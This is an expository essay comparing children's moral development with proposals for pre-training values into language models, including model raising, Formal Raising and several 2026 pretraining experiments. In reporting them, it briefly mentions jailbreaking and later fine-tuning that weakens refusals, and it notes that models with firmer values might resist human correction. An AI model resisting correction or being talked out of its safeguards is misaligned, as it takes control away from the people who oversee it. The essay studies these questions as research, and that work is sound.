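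Other laboratories had mixed results. Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the climber bounced when it reached the top, and found that babies preferred whichever character appeared when the climber bounced. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point up the hill, so the babies may not have understood what it was trying to do.

To settle the matter, 37 laboratories on five continents ran the hill experiment together in a project called ManyBabies 4, which Hamlin helped to lead. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 49.34% chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other.

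This result makes a strong preference in this version of the experiment very unlikely. Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the version with a climber, sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, so a true preference of 60% would hardly ever produce such a result. The 2007 result was close to 100%.

*Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), by a member of the project, considers two possible explanations for why the preference failed to appear, and leaves both open. One is that the original finding was a false positive, or came from some flaw that made babies reach for the helper. The other is that the new version, which used standardised videos, was a bad one, perhaps because the videos were too fast. All the babies in the new version saw the same videos, and in multi-laboratory studies the procedure tends to matter more than who takes part. The second explanation isn't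 very reassuring, since a group of experts designed the videos specifically to produce the effect.

The result also provides little evidence about other kinds of helping, or about older children. An innate trait can appear after six months, as teeth usually do. A baby who did reach for the helper might just like helpful characters, without thinking the hinderer had done anything wrong.

### Paying for fairness

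Researchers can ask older children to give something up. Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven societies. One child in each pair could accept or reject a proposed division of treats. If the child who decided rejected it, neither child got anything. Some divisions gave that child one treat and the partner four, and others did the opposite.

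In all seven societies, children came to reject getting less than their partner, mostly by middle childhood. They began to reject getting more than their partner later, and only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. Rejecting less could be envy, because the child loses one treat while the partner loses four. Rejecting more is better evidence of a concern for fairness, because the child gives up four treats rather than accept them when the partner gets only one.

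So children nearly everywhere seem to come to object to getting less than another child, but whether they also object to getting more depends more on where they grow up. This is some evidence against the view that a motive to be fair develops by itself. But children who accept the larger share may be fair in other ways that the experiment did not measure, such as handing over some of the treats afterwards.

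### Reasons, rules and authority

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked boys about the rules of marbles. In 1932 he reported that younger boys thought of the rules as fixed by their elders, whereas older boys thought the players could agree to change them. He believed children learned this mainly from other children, because a child cannot negotiate with a parent as an equal.

Lawrence Kohlberg extended this idea into a theory of six stages. From the 1950s he interviewed boys around Chicago about moral dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz cannot afford the price a chemist is asking for a drug that might save his dying wife, and the boys had to say whether he should steal it. Kohlberg was interested in their reasons, since someone at any stage could answer yes or no.

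| Stage | What makes an action right | A typical reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't, because he would go to prison |
| 2 | Getting something in return | He should, because he needs his wife at home |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of others | He should, because a good husband would |
| 4 | Keeping law and order | He shouldn't, because society needs people to obey the law |
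| 5 | Respecting the rights and agreements that laws are meant to serve | He should, because her right to live matters more than the chemist's property |
| 6 | Following principles that anyone could accept from any position | He should, as even the chemist would agree if he might be the one dying |

Kohlberg's team followed 58 of the boys for twenty years and found that the boys mostly moved through the stages in order and seldom went backwards. But almost nobody reached stage 6, and the team eventually dropped it from the scoring manual.

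Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg's theory, which was based on interviews with boys, ranked justice above care for particular people. Later reviews found that men and women scored about the same, which weakens her claim about the sexes but doesn't show that the ranking is right. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed studies from 27 countries and found that the lower stages were widespread, while stage 5 was rare in village societies. It seems likelier that Kohlberg had put one tradition's way of arguing at the top of his scale than that villagers reason less well about morality.

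A more basic problem is that the interviews measure what people can put into words. Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If so, an articulate person could give stage 5 reasons for a gut reaction. Language models that do well on Kohlberg's dilemmas could likewise be giving reasons that didn't produce their judgments.

Young children, by contrast, may understand more than they can explain. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues therefore asked them simpler questions, such as whether it is all right to hit someone, and whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. They asked the same questions about acts such as calling a teacher by her first name. By about the age of four, children tend to say that using the first name would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be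 wrong. Turiel calls the rule about names conventional, because it depends on authority and local practice, and the rule about hitting moral, because it does not. On Kohlberg's theory, children this young should think hitting is wrong only because adults punish it.

Critics question whether everyone draws the line between morality and convention where Turiel does. Richard Shweder and colleagues (1987) found that many Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it a serious and universal wrong for a widow to eat fish. Turiel replied that these Hindus believed eating fish harmed the widow and offended her dead husband's spirit, so they might share his idea of morality but disagree about the facts. By contrast, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) found that some adults thought it had been acceptable to whip sailors in past centuries, when captains had the authority to do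 it, although whipping plainly harms the sailor. The distinction seems real and appears early, but harm alone doesn't determine whether people treat a rule as moral or conventional.

### Do children know more than anyone taught them?

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks children are born with some moral knowledge. He bases his argument on Noam Chomsky's claim that children form sentences according to rules that nobody taught them and that most adults couldn't state. Mikhail argues that people judge unfamiliar moral cases quickly and in fine detail. For example, they accept diverting a trolley to save five people, but not dropping a man in front of it to save them. He argues that explaining these judgements requires abstract principles, such as a distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Adults usually can't state that principle, so they can't teach it, yet small children's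 judgements seem to follow it. He concludes that children are born with a universal moral grammar, which they use to break an action down into its causes, intentions and effects before they judge it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a rule must be innate if nobody taught it. Children also learn by watching which actions other people object to, and nobody has counted how many useful examples they see. If a child can work out a rule about intended harm from a handful of examples, as some Bayesian models of rule learning suggest, the rule itself need not be innate. But the child would still need to recognise intentions, and that ability may be innate.

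Language models have since complicated the comparison with grammar, because they learn to write grammatically without any built-in grammar. Text must therefore contain enough information to learn grammar from, at least for a learner that reads thousands of times more words than a child hears. The same may be true of moral rules, in which case a developer could make up for missing innate knowledge with enormous amounts of data. But Mikhail's argument is only about knowing moral rules, which is different from caring about them.

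### The case for raising a model

Aydin and colleagues propose "model raising" in response to a problem they see in pre-training. A model learns to imitate everyone who wrote its training text, kind or cruel, and ends up as a mixture of characters with no settled values of its own. Developers then try to pick out one decent character by fine-tuning, which the group compares to putting lipstick on a pig.

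They propose to fix this by rewriting the training text as one narrator's experience. They argue that the model will then connect its knowledge, skills and values to that narrator, which should make it harder for the model to use the skills against the values. The narrator would also take part in scripted conversations as a student, friend or relative, because people learn trust and reciprocity by taking part, not just by watching. They want this to begin with the first token, or piece of a word, that the model trains on, because they think that by the time of fine-tuning "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed."

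Proponents of raising AI models mostly point to the failings of current practice. People can talk leading models out of their restrictions (jailbreaking), and further training on harmless material can accidentally weaken those restrictions. This shows that values added late in training are fragile, but values added early might be fragile too. Proponents also cite encouraging work from 2023 that used human preferences during pre-training. The rest of their case is the comparison with children, who often become decent people without being able to recite any rules.

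Model raising would require rewriting an enormous amount of text, and the group suggests using an existing model to do it. Such a model can be jailbroken, but nobody would be trying to jailbreak it while it rewrote the text. The new model would then absorb the values the existing model had acquired from ordinary fine-tuning, supposedly more deeply than that model did. This makes model raising less of a process-based target than it sounds, because it changes when and how the model receives its values, but the values still come from the usual human ratings and written principles.

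### Adding rules that a program can check

Values absorbed from stories are hard to inspect. Drechsler and Plump propose to fix this with Formal Raising, in which developers also write some values down as properties that a program can check. Each property has a priority; in their example list, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious physical harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. To compare two actions, the program starts at the highest priority and works down until it finds a level at which one action violates fewer properties than the other. It ranks that action higher, regardless of any violations at lower priorities.

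Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is hiding. Telling the truth violates the property at 100, and lying violates the one at 50. The program compares the actions at 100 first, so it ranks the lie higher. The rules need no explicit exception for lying to save a life, and the program still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. Developers can also make a property strict, so that the program rejects any action that violates it as long as some alternative does not. If two actions are equal at every level, the program reports that it cannot rank one above the other.

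Drechsler and Plump wrote a small working version in the programming language C but did not train a model with it. In the full plan, the program's verdicts would become training examples, and undecided cases would go to a human teacher, who might add a property or a new lesson. Properties could also cover sequences of events, for example by requiring permission before a dangerous action.

The example of the fence between the two houses shows how much the program's decision depends on its list of properties. None of the example properties protects houses. If everyone can get out safely, letting both houses burn violates none of them, but breaking the fence without asking arguably violates the neighbour's autonomy, so the program would let the houses burn. A developer could add a property about serious damage, but only after noticing that it was missing. The program also relies on something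 else to tell it which properties an action violates. Drechsler and Plump accept this, and say that a proof holds only relative to the chosen rules and the description of the world.

In Turiel's terms, all these rules are conventional. One of the paper's suggested security rules is that only authenticated teachers may change the priorities, so an authority determines how lying or causing harm ranks. A four-year-old, by contrast, says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Obedience to the teacher could well be an advantage in a machine that people may need to correct. But it makes Formal Raising a way to inspect and enforce a moral code, with little resemblance to how children acquire one.

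### Does it matter when the values arrive?

Aydin and two of his co-authors have since helped to test the claim about the first token. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution of 35 articles and used an existing model to comment on about a tenth of the training documents. The short, first-person comments discussed each document in light of the constitution. The researchers then trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. They trained one model with the comments throughout pre-training, another with the same comments only in a final stage, and a third without them. They then fine-tuned all the models identically on conversations written in the same voice as the comments.

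One test described 678 situations and gave four options for each, only one of which fitted the constitution. In one case, somebody wants more households to join a composting scheme. The right option is to publish the figures and let people choose, and the wrong ones include giving each household a free bin first so that they feel indebted. The model that had seen comments from the start chose correctly 66.7% of the time, against 55.2% for the model that had seen none. On a separate set of AI dilemmas, which the training did not target, the model with early comments chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model without comments, and about 19 points less often than the model that saw them late. The late comments therefore did not reduce risky choices in these dilemmas, but they did make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably, at least as well as the early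 comments did.

This is the best support so far for starting early, though there are several reasons for caution:

- Before fine-tuning, the early model was barely ahead on the constitution test (52.1% against 49.3%). Most of the advantage on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning in the matching voice.
- In models with 1.7 billion weights, the scores on the constitution test were 37% with early comments, 28% with late ones and 26% with none, where guessing would give 25%. The dilemmas showed almost no benefit. The researchers take this as a sign that the advantage grows with scale, but two sizes are not much of a trend.
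- The model without comments did best on dilemmas about resisting human correction. A model with firmer values might be less willing to let people change them, which would be a serious drawback, although the experiment does not show the cause.
- The researchers trained each version once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance from one run to another.

They also tested whether early values are harder to remove. After further training on chemistry lessons, all the models scored lower on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those that had seen comments from the start still did better than the others. Starting early did not make refusals more durable. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and mixing a few thousand safety examples into the chemistry lessons brought it back down. In the smaller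 models, comments in the third person did little for the constitution scores, a result that bears on the idea of a single narrator.

Two other experiments give less reason to start at the first token. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data that included invented articles, stories and papers about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. This text made up about 1% of the total. Before fine-tuning, it reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions that matched the invented text, and from 40% to 6% on questions that didn't. After fine-tuning, a model trained on such text throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on it only in the last 1% of training. Starting early therefore lowered the rate by two percentage points but required about ten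 times as much invented text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful documents to explain the danger, added examples of refusals, and in some versions marked harmful text with a warning tag. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Starting after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest results when the models generated text in the ordinary way. Starting at the beginning worked best with a method that discards any continuation likely to lead to the warning tag. Models given the material earlier were also trained on more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain why starting later often gave safer results than starting at the beginning.

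All three experiments suggest that developers can wait until fairly late to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or to make better choices in familiar kinds of dilemma. The results differ on broader values. Minder and colleagues found that late comments had no effect on unfamiliar dilemmas, but Tice and colleagues found that late stories worked well. This may be because the stories showed AI systems in the sort of situation the questions were about, while the comments mostly discussed ordinary web pages, so a model trained on the comments had to generalise further. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model both kinds of text both early and late.

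### How far the comparison with a child goes

These experiments changed what a model reads and when. Childhood involves much more, including having a body. A child who gets hit learns how it feels, and on Byrnes's account of sympathy, the pang at someone else's injury comes from that experience. A language model has only descriptions of pain. Rewriting "he was hurt" as "I was hurt" changes the pronoun but causes no pain, and neither model raising nor Formal Raising is meant to supply the missing sensation.

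Children also depend on the people who bring them up, so a parent's approval matters to them before they understand any lesson. A model depends on its developers for everything, but this dependence plays no part in pre-training, which adjusts the weights only to improve the model's predictions. Aydin and colleagues would write a grandfather and a teacher into the training text. The model would learn to predict the grandfather's lines as well as its own character's, but nothing it did could please or disappoint him, because his lines are already written.

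Piaget thought children learned things from their equals that parents could not teach them. Model raising again provides friends only as characters in a script, and they cannot refuse to play with the model if it cheats. Games such as the prisoner's dilemma give a model a partner who can retaliate, but researchers who use them with language models generally start from models that have already been pre-trained. It would also be hard to keep the partners equal if the model became much more capable than the people it dealt with.

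Training gives a model plenty of feedback. The larger models in the experiment by Minder and colleagues went through about 254,000 rounds of adjustment in about 40 hours, but each adjustment corrected a guess about what somebody else had written. A child who grabs a toy, by contrast, sees what happens next, and a parent can respond to that child's particular misunderstanding. In this respect, the late stage of training that proponents of model raising criticize is closer to childhood than pre-training is, because in reinforcement learning the model at least gets a response to its own answers. If someone built the loop that Drechsler and Plump describe, in which undecided cases go back to a teacher, it would extend this kind of feedback to more of the model's development.

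## Learning moral rules from other people

A toddler who pushes his sister hears "no". He learns that he did something wrong, but not which rule he broke. Perhaps he must not push people, or must not push his sister, or must stop people from pushing each other. Most children end up with roughly the rule their parents had in mind. Mikhail thinks they can do this because much of what they need to know is innate. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that ordinary statistical reasoning may be enough.

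### Inferring a rule from a few examples

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, rely on the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. When two rules both fit the examples, each new example makes the narrower rule more likely. Suppose a narrow rule forbids 6 kinds of act, and a broad rule forbids those 6 and 18 others, 24 in all. If the examples are a random selection of what the true rule forbids, any particular example has a probability of 1/6 under the narrow rule and 1/24 under the broad one. Three examples that fit both rules therefore favour the narrow one by

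(1/6)³ ÷ (1/24)³ = 4³ = 64 to 1.

A child who first thought the broad rule ten times as likely as the narrow one would now think the narrow rule about six times as likely as the broad one. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives the example of a friend who rolls a hidden die twelve times and never gets more than five. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so.

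The principle could explain why people learn rules about what one does and not about what one allows. "Don't drop litter" covers fewer cases than "don't drop litter or leave other people's lying there". If every example a child sees is of somebody dropping litter, each one adds support for the narrower rule. The distinction between means and side effects could arise in the same way. A rule against making a classmate cry on purpose, for example to create a diversion, is narrower than a rule against knowingly making a classmate cry, which also covers cases where the crying is a side effect.

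In the 2016 experiments, participants who saw one example of a person intentionally causing an outcome inferred a rule that forbade causing it but not allowing it. That is a strong conclusion, since one example would favour the narrow rule by only 4 to 1 in the arithmetic above. The participants may have expected rules to be about actions before they saw any evidence.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, tested whether people could have learned that expectation from other rules. Some participants first learned three rules against allowing an outcome, and others learned three against producing one. The first group was then more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. Learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In another study, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think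 that a new rule covered accidents too. So the expectation responds to evidence, as it would if people had learned it from many rules about actions. But an innate expectation could also respond to evidence, and these experiments cannot show what people expected before they had learned any rules.

The size principle also works only if the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids, and the acts a parent scolds may not be. Parents mostly react to what they see a child do, and would do so even if they also thought it wrong to stand by, because standing by is harder to notice. The lack of scolding for omissions would then be weak evidence that they are allowed. May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain the wider rules that forbid them too.

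### Whom a rule covers and what it leaves out

A learner also has to work out who must follow a rule. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island shared by two kinds of imaginary creature, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group labelled as breaking a rule, then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

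Seeing four Glerks in a row break the rule would be a suspicious coincidence under a rule for everyone if Glerks were a small minority, but not if nearly all the islanders were Glerks. The participants reasoned this way to some extent. They applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time when the examples came from a group that made up 20% of the island, 39% when it made up half, and 48% when it made up 80%. Children aged seven and eight also responded to the proportions, but children aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone whatever the proportions.

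People responded much less than the formula implies. With a 20% minority, 7 creatures fit the narrow rule and 35 fit the broad one, so four independent examples favour the narrow rule by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. Someone who started with no preference between the two rules should almost never apply the rule to the other group. Partington and colleagues' Bayesian analysis likewise found that people were more inclusive than an unbiased learner would be. The study counts against the idea that only tribal instincts could explain why so many rules apply to one group and not another, since narrow examples can produce narrow rules without such instincts. It also shows that people bring assumptions to the task beyond the size principle.

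No set of rules mentions every possible action, so people need a default for the rest. In experiments described in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who learned a list of prohibitions inferred that anything not on the list was allowed, while people who learned a list of permissions inferred that anything not on the list was forbidden. The inference that an unlisted action was allowed was weaker when the action might do harm. If language models draw the same inferences, a developer who writes a model's principles as a list of prohibitions also teaches it that unlisted actions are generally allowed.

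Nichols doubts that children learn most rules through reward and punishment, since a parent can simply state the rule. May agrees that stating rules matters but thinks reward probably teaches some of the exceptions. For example, children discover that nobody punishes white lies and that hearing one seldom hurts. A more basic limitation, May adds, is that children in Nichols's theory learn mostly from what parents or society treat as a violation, so a child can reason perfectly and still learn a bad rule.

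### Learning how much each person matters

Many moral choices are less about whether a rule applies than about whose interests should count for more. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how a child might learn this from watching other people choose. They assume that a person values an outcome as

*U* = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ α(*j*) × welfare of person *j*,

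where γ is how much the person cares about others in general and α(*j*) is the weight given to person *j*. A child could not learn a separate weight for everyone alive. In the model, the weight therefore comes mainly from a few relationships: being kin, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having exchanged favours, and belonging to a wider circle of cooperators. Each has its own weight, and the weights of all the relationships that apply to somebody add up. (The full list of six principles includes the person's relationship to herself, which determines γ.)

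Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to kin, 0.2 to members of her own group and 0.1 to everyone. The weights add up, so her brother counts for 0.7, a stranger from her own group for 0.3 and a foreigner for 0.1. If she can help either her brother or the foreigner, she will usually help her brother unless the foreigner would gain more than seven times as much. Her niece, who sees several such choices, can infer the three weights and predict how her aunt will treat a cousin the girl has never met. The model allows for people sometimes choosing against their own values, so one odd choice does not greatly change the estimate.

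The learner also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so it can apply what it learns about one member to the others. In a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups, a learner that saw mostly its relatives and its own group soon estimated their weights well, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. The simulation shows that this kind of learning is possible given the right list of relationships, but not that children learn this way or start with such a list.

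A learner can know what an aunt values without sharing her values, so the model includes two ways for learners to change their own weights. The first is external alignment, in which learners move towards the weights of the people they value. If a girl values her mother twice as much as her uncle, and her mother gives strangers a weight of 0.1 while her uncle gives them 0.4, a weighted average would give her a weight of 0.2 for strangers. But she has to value somebody before she can adopt anyone's values. Attachment to a parent could start this process, and so could an innate pleasure in the approval of people one likes, such as Byrnes's Approval Reward.

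External alignment mixes existing values, so it cannot explain where new ones come from. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add internal alignment, in which learners adjust their general weights to fit their feelings about particular people. If the girl comes to care about a foreign friend far more than her weight for foreigners would predict, she may raise that weight. She would then also care more about foreigners she has never met.

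May describes something similar in Americans' attitudes to gay people, which changed within a few decades in nearly every age group. That is too broad a change to be explained by what children were newly taught. He thinks a larger cause was that people already loved a child, relative or friend who then came out as gay, and could not reconcile their love with their general view of gay people. He thinks Nichols's theory leaves out this kind of consistency reasoning. But a person can also become consistent by making an exception for one friend or by ceasing to love him. Neither the model nor the history explains why so many people widened their principles instead.

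In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) argues that people can learn moral ideas their community does not hold. He compares this to how rats learn a maze. Their brains replay routes while they rest and even construct short cuts they have never taken. He thinks people similarly build models of each other by imagining how an action would affect everyone involved, and that this lets them find fault with accepted practices. The rat studies are good evidence that brains learn from imagined events, but criticizing a moral practice is very different from finding food.

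### Artificial agents that look for norms

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes artificial agents that learn rules from one another. The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river. They gain reward by eating apples, which grow back slowly if agents pick too many or let the river get dirty. Each agent assumes that the others follow shared norms while pursuing their own interests, and tries to work out what those norms are.

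The best clue is an agent acting against its own interest. Suppose agents pass up apples on another agent's land 90% of the time if there is a rule against taking them, and 20% of the time otherwise. An observer that starts out 10% confident in the rule should be 33% confident after seeing this once, 69% after seeing it twice and 91% after three times. (These numbers are invented, but the agents update their beliefs by the same formula.)

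In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 norms it considered possible. It learned most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier systems that learned norms from punishment by model-free methods needed millions of steps. When all five norms were in force, groups gathered more apples and ruined fewer fields than groups without norms.

But the newcomer also believed in many norms that did not exist. On average, it found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real (about four real and nine false). Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. Others arose by accident. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, no agent ever moved while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. It also tended to miss a real duty. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaners in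 apples but had to chase them to do it, and because the farmers often failed, the newcomer doubted that the duty existed. A human child who saw the farmer running would probably guess what he was trying to do.

As new agents replaced those that died, a prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because only the few agents with a given role demonstrated them. In another experiment, three agents began with no norms. Each tried out possible rules and took the others' trials as evidence, until they all believed in the same rules, many of which served no purpose.

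The agents did not punish each other. Instead, the researchers gave each agent a built-in penalty for breaking any norm it believed in, reasoning that designers can often build machines with a motivation to comply. This isolates how agents learn the norms, but leaves out the harder half of the alignment problem, which is motivating agents to follow them. The penalty also helps explain the useless rules, because an agent penalized for breaking any rule has no reason to check whether the rule serves a purpose.

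### Copying the majority and the admired

People do not always infer a rule and then decide whether to follow it. Often they just do what most others do. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who founded much of the modern study of cultural evolution, modelled this in 1985. Suppose a newcomer meets three people at random, and a share *p* of the population holds some belief. If the newcomer copied one of the three at random, two believers out of three would convert the newcomer two-thirds of the time, and the belief would stay equally common. A conformist gives the majority extra influence, *D*, which runs from 0 for random copying to 1 for always joining the majority. The share in the next generation is then

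*p*′ = *p* + *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

If 60% of people in a village think it shameful to report a relative's violence and *D* is 0.5, the share in the next generation is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.624. The increases accumulate, and after eight generations the share is above 90%. If the share had started at 40%, it would have fallen to 37.6% in the next generation, and the belief would eventually have almost disappeared. The formula doesn't depend on whether the belief is good or bad, so conformity entrenches whatever was common at the start.

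Following a majority can still be sensible. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and form their opinions separately, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people also treat agreement as evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone and not just for one society. But agreement is weaker evidence when people have copied each other, because they did not form their opinions independently. If 90% of a village agree after eight generations of conformity, their agreement provides no more evidence than the first generation's opinions did.

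People also copy those whom others respect. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that this evolved as a way to learn skills. A young hunter cannot easily tell which of a great hunter's habits matter, so he copies many of them, including some that have nothing to do with hunting. If someone prestigious adopts a new moral idea, this kind of copying can spread it where conformity would have eliminated it. However, people may admire someone for wealth or marksmanship, which are weak evidence of good moral judgement.

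Social media lets researchers observe how social approval affects the way people express moral views. William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users with software trained to recognise moral outrage. Users whose outrage drew more likes and shares than usual expressed more of it later. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated site supported the idea that approval was one cause of the increase. Users also matched the level of outrage around them. Those in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, responded less to likes, apparently because they already knew what their group expected.

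The study measured what people wrote, so it cannot show whether they became angrier or only learned to sound angrier. Developers who train a language model on human ratings are similarly uncertain whether the model holds the values it expresses.

### Values as words, behaviour as appropriateness

Some people who compare brains with language models think that human values are mainly verbal concepts. On this view, a child learns what "fair" and "cruel" mean largely from how people use the words, and each word acquires pleasant or unpleasant associations. An adult making a decision asks, often in words, which option would be fair, and plans accordingly. Innate drives influence but do not determine which concepts appeal to people. The theory is speculative, but it explains how a book or a conversation can change a person's values without any change in rewards, which is difficult to explain with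 theories based on rewards alone.

If the theory is right, text contains most of what a machine needs to learn morality. Swindlers are a problem for the theory, though, because they understand honesty very well and use that understanding to seem honest. Something else must connect the concept to a person's behavior, and in this theory it is reward learning, imitation and deliberate self-control. Text describes all three, but a machine can read about self-control without acquiring it.

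*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a different concern about values put into words. A written principle may not record why people hold it or how it relates to their other values, so an AI system may apply it badly in a new situation. The paper calls for more structured descriptions of values but acknowledges that such models are still mostly theoretical.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues explain human behaviour almost entirely without personal values. They propose that people mostly act by completing patterns, implicitly asking what someone like them would do in a situation like this one and then doing it. What counts as appropriate depends on the setting, so a joke can suit a pub and offend at a funeral. Communities maintain norms by sanctioning, which means rewarding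 some behaviour and punishing other behaviour. People can state some norms, but they follow many others that they can't put into words.

This theory is an unusually good fit for how language models work, and it gives developers a more modest target. They would only have to make a system that behaves appropriately in each setting, rather than find values that all people share. But what counts as appropriate depends on the community. In a society where slavery is normal, returning a runaway slave is appropriate, and a system that had learned the local norms perfectly would do it. The theory allows for people to contest a norm and change what their community sanctions, but it does not specify which side a machine should take while they are still arguing.

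### How much of this pre-training already does

Pre-training exposes a language model to descriptions of more quarrels, apologies and punishments than any child could witness. Learning which promises people take seriously, and how angry they get when one is broken, helps the model predict how a story about a broken promise continues. Pre-training therefore seems to cover the first half of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, in which a learner infers how other people weigh each other's welfare. The second half, in which learners set their own weights, is largely missing. A language model can learn enough about the values of an abolitionist and a slave trader to continue a speech by either man without having to adopt the values of either.

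A model in pre-training also faces no sanctions, since this stage corrects only its predictions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions both reveal that a norm exists and give others a motive to comply. Text about punishment reveals norms to the model. Human ratings in later training give it something like a motive to comply, but they create the same problem as likes on social media.

The model has no stake in the outcome either. The agents in the orchard go hungry if nobody cleans the river, while a language model loses nothing if people stop keeping their promises. A model may not need a stake to learn what the norms are, but without one it may be less likely to notice that a norm is pointless or cruel, since the people who suffer under a bad norm are often the first to object. However, people with a stake also bend norms in their own favour, so developers might prefer a model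 without one.

Finally, the model cannot choose whom to learn from. A child can pay more attention to a kind grandmother than to a rude stranger, but standard pre-training weights every word equally, so the people who write the most have the most influence. Developers make some of these choices when they filter the text or repeat the parts they think best.

Pre-training is not conformist in Boyd and Richerson's sense. If 60% of the relevant text supports a view, a model that predicts perfectly will express it 60% of the time, which corresponds to a *D* of zero. Conformity can enter when people use the model, because developers often make its answers more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probability of each option and rescales the results, so 60% becomes 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If a second model learned only from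 the first one's answers and used the same setting, it would express the view about 83% of the time, and a third model trained the same way on the second's answers would express it about 96% of the time. Real models also learn from human text and adapt to their users, so the drift should be slower. But three generations of models can pass in a couple of years, whereas the village needed eight human generations to get above 90%.

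## Reasoning about what people would agree to

Copying the majority spreads a bad rule as easily as a good one, and even a good rule can give the wrong answer in a case nobody foresaw. People need some way to judge the rules, and one way is to ask what everyone affected would agree to.

Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman have turned this idea into a psychological theory called resource-rational contractualism. In their theory, the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is for the people involved to negotiate. But negotiating takes time, and some of those people may be impossible to reach, so people use methods that take less effort and usually give a similar result. Such a method is resource-rational when the effort it saves outweighs the mistakes it causes.

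### Cheaper ways to reach an agreement

According to Levine and colleagues, people can save effort by replacing the negotiation, either by imagining it or by reusing the result of an old one. They can also save effort by agreeing on something general, such as a rule, which then settles many cases at once. Combining these gives nine methods, which two flatmates might use like this:

| What the agreement covers | Negotiating | Imagining the negotiation | Reusing an old result |
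|---|---|---|---|
| One case | They discuss tonight's dishes | Virtual bargaining: would she agree to my leaving them until morning? | She didn't mind last time |
| How much each person's interests count | They argue about whose exams matter more this month | Implied valuation: if I leave them, how little will she think I care about her? | They count each other's interests about equally |
| A rule for many cases | They draw up a rota | Universalization: what if everyone left the dishes? | "Whoever cooks doesn't wash up" |

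Psychologists have usually treated respect for rules and concern for welfare as competing systems, as Cushman himself did in his earlier account of the footbridge dilemma. The new theory treats both as approximations to a bargain. This would explain why the weight people give each other's interests changes with the situation. A kindergarten teacher, for example, gives his pupils' interests far more weight than his elderly parents' on a working day, and far less when he visits his parents for the holidays. If he were simply trying to increase welfare, his pupils' interests should count just as much during the holidays. But he has in effect agreed to look after the children only while he is at work.

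People rarely negotiate such weights openly. Levine and colleagues think they do it through emotions, with people showing anger to demand that they count for more and remorse to accept such a demand. For example, an employee might get angry when his boss celebrates a colleague's birthday but not his. He probably cares less about the missed celebration than about what the boss seems to think of him.

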